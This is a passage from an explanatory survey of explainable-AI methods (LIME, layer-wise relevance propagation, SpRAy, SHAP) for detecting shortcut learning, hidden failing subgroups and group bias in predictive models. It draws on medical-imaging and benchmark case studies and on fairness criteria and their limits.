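# Explainable AI for finding failure modes and biased subgroups in predictive systems, and for reducing bias automatically

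## How an accurate predictor can fail a group, and what counts as an explanation

A predictive system is a trained model, with its decision rule, that outputs a score, a class or a forecast about a case, such as how likely a borrower is to default or whether an X-ray shows a disease. Developers fit the model to past cases with known answers ("labels") and test it on cases they held back. They usually summarize the results in one number, such as the share of cases the system got right. That number can be high even if the system does badly on some subgroup. A subgroup is any set of cases that share a property, whether or not anyone has named it.

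Two fields work on this problem: algorithmic fairness, which compares how systems treat different groups of people, and explainable AI (XAI), which looks for ways to make the basis of a model's predictions understandable to humans. A recent survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes them as largely independent. People want to combine them because an explanation that exposed what a model was wrongly relying on could help developers work out who was harmed and repair the model. But where a system fails, why it fails there and whether the difference is unjust are separate questions, and evidence that answers one often doesn't answer the others.

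### An invented example

Suppose a system uses chest X-rays to predict whether a patient has an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). A hospital tests it on 10,000 patients, of whom 9,000 come from general wards and 1,000 from a cardiac clinic. The system is right for 95% of the ward patients and 70% of the clinic patients, so its overall accuracy is 92.5%. Of the clinic patients, 200 have a pacemaker.

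| Patients | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General wards | 9,000 | 8,550 | 95% |
| Clinic, no pacemaker | 800 | 620 | 77.5% |
| Clinic, pacemaker | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,250 | 92.5% |

The system is right for only 40% of the pacemaker patients, which is worse than a coin toss. Breaking accuracy down by sex would not reveal this. If each row is half men and half women, and the system does equally well on both within each row, accuracy is 92.5% for both sexes. Breaking it down by age helps little, even though pacemaker patients tend to be old. If all 200 of them are among 5,000 patients over 65, and everyone else is spread evenly, accuracy is 91.4% for the older half and 93.6% for the younger half. Few people would suspect such a large failure from a gap of two points.

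Suppose the cause is the model's training data, which came from a hospital that fitted pacemakers mostly to patients whose hearts had already enlarged. In that hospital, a pacemaker was a good predictor of an enlarged heart. The clinic also fits pacemakers to patients with a slow heartbeat and a heart of normal size. The system flags all 200, but only 80 have the condition. The pacemaker is a shortcut (or spurious correlation), an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. Radiologists diagnose cardiomegaly from the ratio of heart width to chest width, which should be below 0.5, and a pacemaker changes neither width. The resulting errors form a failure mode, which is a repeatable pattern of errors rather than scattered mistakes.

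*Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a study of two models on public collections of chest X-rays, reported a close tie between pacemakers and cardiomegaly in both. A better-measured case is collapsed lung, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). The paper evaluated a model by its AUC, the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a chest drain in the picture and 0.77 for those without. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one. So the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated, and the model did worse on untreated patients,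 whose lives may depend on a diagnosis. "Hidden stratification" is the paper's term for unrecognized subsets of this kind inside a labelled class.

Testing on held-out cases often doesn't reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the test cases often contain the same correlation as the training cases, so the model scores well. Its performance drops later, in a setting where the correlation weakens or disappears.

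The usual breakdowns by recorded attributes don't reliably catch the problem either. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang et al., 2025) used a large set of chest X-rays with 20 such attributes, including sex, age and accompanying illnesses. An algorithm that ignored these attributes and grouped the images by appearance and by the model's own predictions repeatedly found groups with accuracy below 60%, when most groups were near 90%. No group defined by the recorded attributes scored that low. The low-scoring groups also did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity, so the result shows which groups of images the model fails on but not what kind of patients are in them.

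### Measuring errors group by group

Accuracy counts missed diseases and false alarms alike as errors. To separate them, let Y = 1 if the patient has the condition and Ŷ = 1 if the system flags it. Suppose 200 of the 800 clinic patients without a pacemaker have an enlarged heart. The system flags 110 of these 200, and also 90 of the 600 patients with normal hearts.

| Measure | Formula | Pacemaker | No pacemaker |
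| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1) | 80/80 = 100% | 110/200 = 55% |
| False positive rate | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0) | 120/120 = 100% | 90/600 = 15% |
| Precision | P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1) | 80/200 = 40% | 110/200 = 55% |

The pacemaker patients have perfect sensitivity. Someone who checked only for missed disease would conclude that the system serves them best.

Many systems output a score R between 0 and 1, then apply a threshold to reach a yes or no. The score is calibrated if it works as a probability: P(Y = 1 given R = r) = r. Of the patients who score 0.9, nine in ten should have the condition. Only four in ten pacemaker patients have it, so a system that gives them all 0.9 is badly calibrated for them. Calibration is independent of how well a model ranks cases. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal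 and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal outputs of a medical image model and got an AUC of 0.905 for cardiomegaly, but the predicted probabilities were too high. Small samples limit this measure and every other in its family. In the paper's test data for collapsed lung, one scanner had produced only four images with the disease, too few for a calibration curve to be of much use.

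Fairness researchers turn such rates into criteria by comparing them across groups. The group variable A usually records a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Two criteria come up constantly:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 given A = a) is the same for every group a.
- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0.

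Demographic parity requires equal rates of flagging (or of lending, or hiring), and equalized odds requires equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Parity can also rule out a perfect predictor. The formulas work for any grouping, so in the pacemaker example A can stand for having a pacemaker. The actual system flags 100% of pacemaker patients and 25% of the others. A perfect system would flag 40% and 25%, the percentages who have enlarged hearts, which would satisfy equalized odds but violate parity.

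Equalized odds has a weakness too, because it assumes that Y is accurate. If the recorded outcome is "arrested again" and the police watch one group more closely, equal error rates against that record mean little. The criteria can also be mathematically impossible to satisfy together.

### Kinds of explanation

These counts show where the system fails but don't establish the cause. The pacemaker patients might also be frailer than the rest, or more often lying down for the X-ray, and either difference could cause the errors. Some failures may involve no shortcut at all. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report on a hip-fracture model that caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of subtle ones, which are hard to see and made up 38 of the 643 fractures in the test.

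XAI methods are meant to supply the missing reason, which can take quite different forms. Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. For an image, the features are pixels and the numbers make a heat map, which on a pacemaker patient's X-ray might be brightest over the device. A concept-based explanation uses properties that people have names for and that the model represents internally. For example, researchers find the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to "pacemaker" and measure how sensitive the output is to it. A counterfactual explanation is a minimally changed input that would receive a different prediction, such as the same X-ray with the pacemaker painted out, which the model now classifies as "normal".

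Explanation by training example identifies the training records that most influenced a prediction, which here might be old X-rays of pacemaker patients with enlarged hearts. Some models are simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score that a doctor can add up by hand. Such a score would list the pacemaker and the points assigned to it.

Delzer and Bender distinguish local methods, which explain one decision, from global ones, which characterize the model's behaviour in general. A good deal hangs on this. If the pacemaker drives the prediction for all 200 patients, then all 200 heat maps may light up over the device, including those of the 80 patients for whom the system was right. Nothing in a single map separates a correct flag from a false alarm, and nothing in it indicates whether the same thing happens to two patients or two thousand. To get from explanations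 to a pattern of errors, someone has to collect many of them, sort them and compare the result with the true outcomes. (Algorithms can help with the sorting, and others search for high-error subgroups without using explanations at all.)

What counts as an explanation also depends on who wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* lists several things people could mean when they ask for one: information about the training data, audits of accuracy, the factors that weighed most in a person's case, or what that person might change to get a different result. A rejected borrower has most use for the last two, while an engineer looking for a failure mode may learn more from the first two.

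### Bias and injustice

Bias, in the neutral sense, is a systematic difference in errors or outcomes between subgroups. Danks and London (2017) use the word similarly in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, defining bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. Their example is employment in the United States, where women were 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures deviate from women's share of the general population. Whether either is a moral bias depends on a moral standard and on how the imbalance arose. Other writers include moral judgment in the definition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for example, uses "unjust" and "discriminatory" alongside "inaccurate" to define algorithmic bias. The neutral sense is more practical because people can agree by counting that a difference exists before they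 argue about whether it wrongs anyone.

Counting errors will not settle that argument, because the harm an error does depends on how the prediction is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a risk score that produces more false positives for Black prisoners than for white ones. This seems unfair to Black prisoners if a high score keeps people in jail, but much less unfair if it brings them helpful services. Similarly, 120 false alarms about enlarged hearts are a nuisance if each leads to a quick ultrasound, but serious if each rules out an operation. Accurate predictions can be objectionable too. If past discrimination has left one group poorer, a bank that correctly predicts more defaults in that group and refuses loans accordingly may compound the earlier wrong.

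Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs does not solve this problem, because the remaining inputs often carry the same information. Hardt and colleagues call these "redundant encodings". A permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute is a proxy. The standard example is the American ZIP code, which correlates with race because of housing segregation. Philosophers disagree over exactly what counts as a proxy. On one account, an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its correlation with the protected attribute, so the ZIP code does not qualify because it also tracks income. On another, the ZIP code qualifies because past discrimination produced the correlation. Either way, a proxy need not be a shortcut. A ZIP code may still predict repayment well in new data, so a test for spurious correlations could pass a model that discriminates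 by neighbourhood.

### Where a repair can act

Mitigation, a change meant to reduce bias, can act on the data, the training or the decision rule. For the pacemaker patients, the hospital could gather more X-rays that show a pacemaker and a normal heart. It could retrain the model to give more weight to errors on the worst-served group, or to penalize reliance on the pacemaker. Or it could change only the threshold.

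Hardt and colleagues developed that last approach, which sets a threshold for each group, with some randomization where equalized odds requires it. It needs only the scores, group memberships and true outcomes, so it takes little computation and works on models that can't be inspected. But it can't add information that the score lacks. If all 200 pacemaker patients have the same score, any fixed threshold flags all of them or none. Flagging none raises accuracy in the subgroup from 40% to 60% but misses all 80 enlarged hearts. Improving the predictions themselves would require new data or retraining.

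Each of these repairs, as described, requires knowing that pacemakers are the problem. Delzer and Bender note that many correction methods need group labels, which record the subgroup a case belongs to, for at least some of the data, and that these labels are rarely available in practice. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes a similar problem in medical imaging, where clinically important failures do not always correspond to the attributes developers have recorded.

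## Case reports: faults that came to light when someone read the explanations

XAI is known for exposing causes like the pacemaker largely because of a few cases published between 2015 and 2020, in which researchers read an explanation and found a fault that good accuracy figures had hidden. The models are now old, but papers still open with these cases. Delzer and Bender, for example, retold the wolf, the horse and the pneumonia X-rays in 2026. The cases differ a lot in how firmly researchers confirmed the fault and in how much the explanation helped them find it.

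### A pneumonia model that doctors could read

The earliest case began in the mid-1990s, when a large project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they took the rule to the doctors, who consider asthma a serious risk factor. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real, because hospitals had probably admitted asthmatic patients at once, perhaps straight to intensive care, and the care had worked.

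*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project then decided against the neural networks. The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they worried that a network that had learned this pattern might have learned others that nobody could see, for example that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because they could change its single asthma weight by hand.

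Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets (14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died) with a more flexible model that people can still read. It is a generalized additive model with some pairwise terms:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value means more risk than average. A doctor reads the model one graph at a time. The baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. The age curve is −0.27 for patients under 50 and rises to +0.35 at 86. If every other term is zero, the risk is 8% for a patient under 50 and 14% for one aged 86.

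The asthma term was below zero again. An expert can delete or redraw that term without changing the rest of the model. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also below zero, and the researchers suspected the same cause but had not yet investigated. Other graphs exposed oddities in the data. For example, the heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 because whoever compiled the data had entered normal rates as 0, which left no patients with a recorded rate in that range. The model was readable without being less accurate, as its AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than those of the four alternatives in the comparison.

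The evidence for the cause comes from the doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma. Nobody ran an experiment, and withholding care from asthmatic patients to check would be unethical. Asthma is also not a shortcut in the strict sense, because the pattern should hold in new data as long as hospitals keep treating these patients aggressively. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. Deciding whether the asthma term was a fault therefore required someone who knew what the prediction was for, which the graph alone could not show.

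### LIME and the wolf in the snow

Most accurate models don't come apart into terms like this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a way around the problem called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. For a photo, it works like this:

1. Split the photo into patches of similar pixels.
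2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the complicated model on each copy and record the probability it gives to the class in question, say "wolf".
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which patches are visible.

In the last step, LIME looks for the weights w that minimize

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w · z′)²

where z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of visible (1) and hidden (0) patches, and f(z) is the complicated model's output. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original photo x grows, so copies close to the original count most. LIME also caps the number of non-zero weights, so that a person can take them in. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. The method needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to run it.

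In a famous demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. They trained it on 20 photos, hand-picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and confirmed on 60 more that it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the LIME explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

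The researchers knew about the model's fault before they ran LIME, although the experiment is often retold as a case of LIME revealing an unknown fault in a real model. They were testing whether people would notice the fault, and nearly half of the students suspected it from the photos alone. The same students answered both before and after seeing the explanations, and there was no comparison group, so a second look at the photos may account for some of the change.

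A text classifier in the same paper is a better example, because nobody had planted its fault. It sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanations gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Other researchers had published classifiers trained on the same collection without noticing the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested the classifier on religious texts from elsewhere, where its accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many of the suspect words scored 69.0% on those texts but only 88.6% on the original test, so anyone choosing by the original test would have picked the model that did worse on the new texts.

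LIME can't remove a patch from a photo, so it fills the patch with something else, commonly the patch's own average colour. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that snow filled with its average colour still looks like snow, so this filler hides very little. The choice of filler can matter a great deal. With a different network and a husky photo, hiding all but one patch in average colours left the probability of "Eskimo dog" at 77%, but hiding them in black cut it to 9%. The paper takes this as a reason to doubt the snow explanation. The wolf classifier did use snow, as its answers on the 60 photos showed, but a LIME heat map alone would be shaky evidence of that.

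### The horse and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault they had not planted. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.) They compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photos that researchers had used for years. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes small regions of an image statistically. The two recognized horses about equally well.

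To explain the predictions, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the model's output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron hands its share of the score down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) · Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance that neuron j has received, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. Suppose the output for "horse" is 10, and neurons A and B contributed to it in the ratio 8 to 2. A receives 8 and B receives 2. If a pixel in the corner contributed three times as much to A as a pixel on the horse's body, the corner pixel gets 6 of A's 8 and the body pixel gets 2. If B was fed only by the body pixel, that pixel gets B's 2 as well, for a total of 4. The pixel scores add up to 10 again, so the heat map divides up the whole prediction. (Real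 networks need variants of the rule to keep the numbers stable.)

The neural network's heat maps were brightest on the horse and rider. The Fisher vector model's were often brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photos carried a copyright tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photo, the Fisher vector model no longer recognized the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the heat maps that the model relied on the tag, because they show that changing the tag changes the answer.

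### Sorting the heat maps by machine

Reading heat maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also built SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which groups similar maps. It computes an LRP map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and links each map to those most similar to it. It stores these links in a matrix W, with a 1 for each linked pair, and computes the eigenvalues of L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix of the number of links each map has. If the maps fall into completely separate groups, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups. Real groups overlap a little, so SpRAy looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a sudden jump. A person then looks at examples from each group and judges whether the model's strategy there makes sense.

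On the horse photos, SpRAy found four strategies: a horse with its rider, the hurdles and other surroundings of a riding event, the tag in portrait photos, and the tag in landscape photos. The tag presumably counted as two strategies because SpRAy compares the position of the heat, and resizing photos of different shapes to one size puts the tag in different places. SpRAy could therefore have more trouble finding a shortcut that moves freely around the image.

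SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network, which had seemed to be the sound model of the two. The network takes only square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photos by repeating the pixels at their edges. Around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this, a rare recorded case of experts reading explanations of a faulty model without seeing the fault. Delzer and Bender, who used SpRAy to produce group labels for repairs, report that it works poorly with complex features and very rare subgroups.

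### X-rays that identified the hospital

People cite medical cases to argue that these faults matter outside benchmarks. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were positive, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. A model trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Ranking patients only by which hospital they came from gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images, so much of the model's 0.931 could have come from telling the hospitals apart.

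To check, the researchers drew training sets of 20,000 patients in which only the split of pneumonia between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals differed more, the model scored higher on test data from those same hospitals and lower on data from Indiana, as one would expect if it was using the hospital as a shortcut.

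The heat maps played a smaller part than retellings suggest. Delzer and Bender, for example, describe a pneumonia model that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers, but Zech and colleagues made their heat maps for a separate network, which they had trained to identify the hospital. It did so almost perfectly, and the maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture, so the X-rays contained information that a pneumonia model could use. The table above is the evidence that the pneumonia models did use such information, but it doesn't show that they relied on the tokens in particular. Much of the rest of the image also gave away the hospital. On average, nearly three quarters of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the NIH with 95% certainty. The researchers also learned that two departments at Mount Sinai used scanners from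 different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with the colours inverted. They noticed the visible differences by looking at the X-rays themselves.

Explanations contributed more to finding the fault in the COVID-19 case. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. They had taken their positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. Joseph Janizek, who helped expose the problem, told the Allen School (2021) that this "allows an AI system to just learn to recognize datasets". DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and found that they lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

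Their heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows left over from journal figures, and the edges of the image. As a second kind of explanation, they trained a network to redraw negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, and vice versa. It changed the lungs, but also the side markers and the borders. To test whether the model relied on such features, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative patient in one pair of X-rays, which raised the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient about a millionfold. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

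DeGrave and colleagues also conclude that some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, work at other hospitals, so a model can pass an external test for the wrong reasons. If they are right, external testing can't replace examining what the model bases its predictions on. As for harm, Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts* reported evidence that several hospitals had deployed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though perhaps only for research.

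Some later heat maps have been harder to interpret. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) found highlights on plausible parts of the lungs, but also on monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, which it describes only as "possibly" shortcuts. A highlighted breathing tube might mean that the model uses tubes as a sign of COVID-19, but it is hard to tell without an edit like the marker swap.

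### The missing denominator

These cases show that accurate models can rely on things they shouldn't, and that explanations have sometimes led people to the fault. They don't show how often either happens, because researchers write up the heat map that highlights a copyright tag but rarely the many that look reasonable, some of which may come from faulty models. Researchers need models known to be faulty to measure the miss rate, and models known to be sound to measure the false-alarm rate. Experiments with planted faults provide both, and the best of them don't tell viewers which faults, if any, were planted.

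*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) automates one step, the move from single explanations to a pattern. Its pipeline masks tenth-of-a-second slices of a recording and fits a random forest to the classifier's responses, much as LIME fits a linear model. It then silences everything except the most important tenth of the clip, and six audio-language models describe what remains. A language model extracts recurring concepts from the descriptions of 30 clips per class, keeping those on which at least three of the six models agree.

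For the test, the researchers selected training clips in which a target sound always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. They counted the classifier as having learned the shortcut if it did significantly worse on clips without the second sound. Recall in the table is the average of the share of target clips classified correctly and the share of other clips classified correctly.

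| Target and second sound | Recall with second sound | Recall without | Telltale concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The pipeline clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts but was vague about the fourth, wind. Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms for the dog classifier, which had not learned its shortcut, or for five others trained on clips without the second sound, but this result depends on what counts as a false alarm. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the concepts included "Explosion" and "Beep". The researchers attribute "Explosion" to the audio models misidentifying dense clapping. They trace "Beep",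 which had more agreement than "Applause" itself, to music cut off by the silencing, and suggest that it may point to a real shortcut in the data. Their scoring could not settle whether these were false alarms, because a classifier trained without the second sound passed as long as its target sound appeared somewhere in the list.

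## What mathematics allows one to infer about bias from an explanation

Experiments with planted faults measure how well explanations work on the models tested, while a theorem can cover a whole class of models if its assumptions hold. For bias, the most useful result is an identity that divides the difference between two groups' average predictions exactly among the model's inputs. Other results tightly limit what one can conclude from those numbers.

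### Dividing a prediction, then dividing a gap

The most popular feature attributions come from SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method based on game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the input features as the players and a prediction as the winnings. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep the values they have for the person in question and the others take random values from the data. The attribution to feature i is

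φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In other words, reveal the person's features one at a time in a random order, note how far the average output moves when feature i's turn comes, and average this over all possible orders.

In any one order, the output starts at the model's overall average (nothing revealed) and ends at the person's own prediction (everything revealed). The movements therefore add up to the difference between the two, and so do their averages:

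Σ φᵢ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

This is the additivity property. Now average both sides over the people in group A, do the same for group B, and subtract. The overall average E[f(X)] cancels:

Σ (mean φᵢ in A − mean φᵢ in B) = mean prediction in A − mean prediction in B

Each term on the left is one feature's share of the gap. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same split by building the group difference into v. If the predictions are yes-or-no decisions, the gap is the violation of demographic parity. Averaging only over people who truly have the condition splits the gap in sensitivity instead.

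This is easy to check by hand for a linear model, because revealing a feature's value changes the output by the feature's weight times the value's distance from its mean, regardless of the order in which features are revealed. An example is a credit score f = 2 × income + 1 × postcode score, applied to two groups of equal size with the same mean income.

| Feature | Mean, group A | Mean, group B | Mean attribution, A | Mean attribution, B | Share of gap |
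| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income (weight 2) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode score (weight 1) | 4 | 2 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Race (not an input) | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | 14 | 12 | +1 | −1 | 2 |

The whole gap of 2 falls on postcode and none of it on race.

### What the shares leave open

An auditor who looked only at the attribution to race would pass this model. Begley and colleagues produced the same result with a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They retrained it with a penalty for any change in output when they switched a person's recorded sex. The attribution to sex fell to zero, while the shares attributed to marital status and "relationship" (whose values include "husband" and "wife") rose. But the gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions only fell from 0.193 to 0.184, and the new model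 agreed with the old one on more than 98% of test cases.

A model can also use sex and have almost no gap. When the same researchers corrected the original network to satisfy demographic parity, the shares of sex and relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and the other features. The size of the gap therefore doesn't show whether a model uses sex, because a model that ignores sex can still have a large one.

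Begley and colleagues point out that nobody can hide the total this way, since the shares must add up to the real gap. But anyone can calculate the total without an explanation, by subtracting one group's average prediction from the other's. The explanation adds only how the gap is divided into shares, and their own experiment shows how easily a developer can change that division.

The split also can't show whether using postcode is legitimate, because the table would be identical whether the postcode score measured flood risk or recorded where banks refused to lend two generations ago. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) notes that dividing a gap among features ignores causal links between them, and describes an alternative that divides it among causal paths, such as race → postcode → score. Someone has to supply the causal diagram for this. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence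 (AI)* makes the more general point that observational data can't establish that a model's reasoning is fair without causal assumptions.

### Correlated features change the answer

The definition of v above gives the hidden features random values regardless of what the revealed ones are. This is the interventional version. The conditional version draws the hidden features only from people who match on the revealed ones:

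- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) given X_S = x_S]

The two agree when the features are independent, and can differ widely when they aren't. If the table in the credit example also includes race, which the model ignores, and income is unrelated to race and postcode, the interventional shares stay at 2 for postcode and 0 for race. In the conditional version, revealing that someone belongs to group A raises the expected score by 1, because group A has higher postcode scores. Race gets that point if it is revealed before postcode and nothing if it is revealed after, so its average share is half a point in group A and minus half a point in group B. The conditional shares of the gap are therefore 1 for postcode and 1 for race, although the model and its predictions haven't changed.

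Researchers disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional Shapley values. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) calls it misleading to credit a feature that the model ignores. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for risk management. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) offers a common compromise, that the right choice depends on the purpose. I expect an auditor checking for bias to want both, since the interventional share reflects whether the model uses race and the conditional share reflects whether race predicts the score. Readers can learn little from a reported "SHAP value of race" unless the report names the version.

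The interventional version has its own weakness. It mixes one person's values with other people's, so it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Training does little to constrain the model's output on such combinations. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. It also proves that this can be prevented by shuffling each column of the data independently and computing SHAP values on the shuffled table. A small average value then does mean that removing the feature has little effect on the model's output over such shuffled data. Race would correctly pass this test in the credit example, because the test checks whether the model uses a feature, not whether the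 model is fair.

Correlation between features also makes their rankings unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider two features so alike that a model may rely on either, depending on the random seed used in training. A ranking faithful to each model must put one feature first after some training runs and the other first after the rest. Their proof, which they checked by computer, shows that no ranking can be faithful, stay the same after retraining and order every pair. If one of the two features is a proxy for race and the other is innocuous, an audit of a single model ranks the proxy higher about half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and recommend averaging the attributions of 25 or more models and reporting ties.

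The paper's description of such an audit as a coin flip needs qualifying. Each ranking can be correct for its own model, which may be what an auditor of the model in use needs, but the audit doesn't carry over to the next version. The result also requires the two features to matter about equally, and the paper's simulations differ on how close to equal they must be. At a correlation of 0.9 and the same modest difference in effect, the rankings flip 48% of the time in one simulation and never in another.

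### What an attribution can't reveal about the model

People often read an attribution as a prediction about what would happen if the feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, proved that this can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

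- Completeness, their name for the additivity property above.
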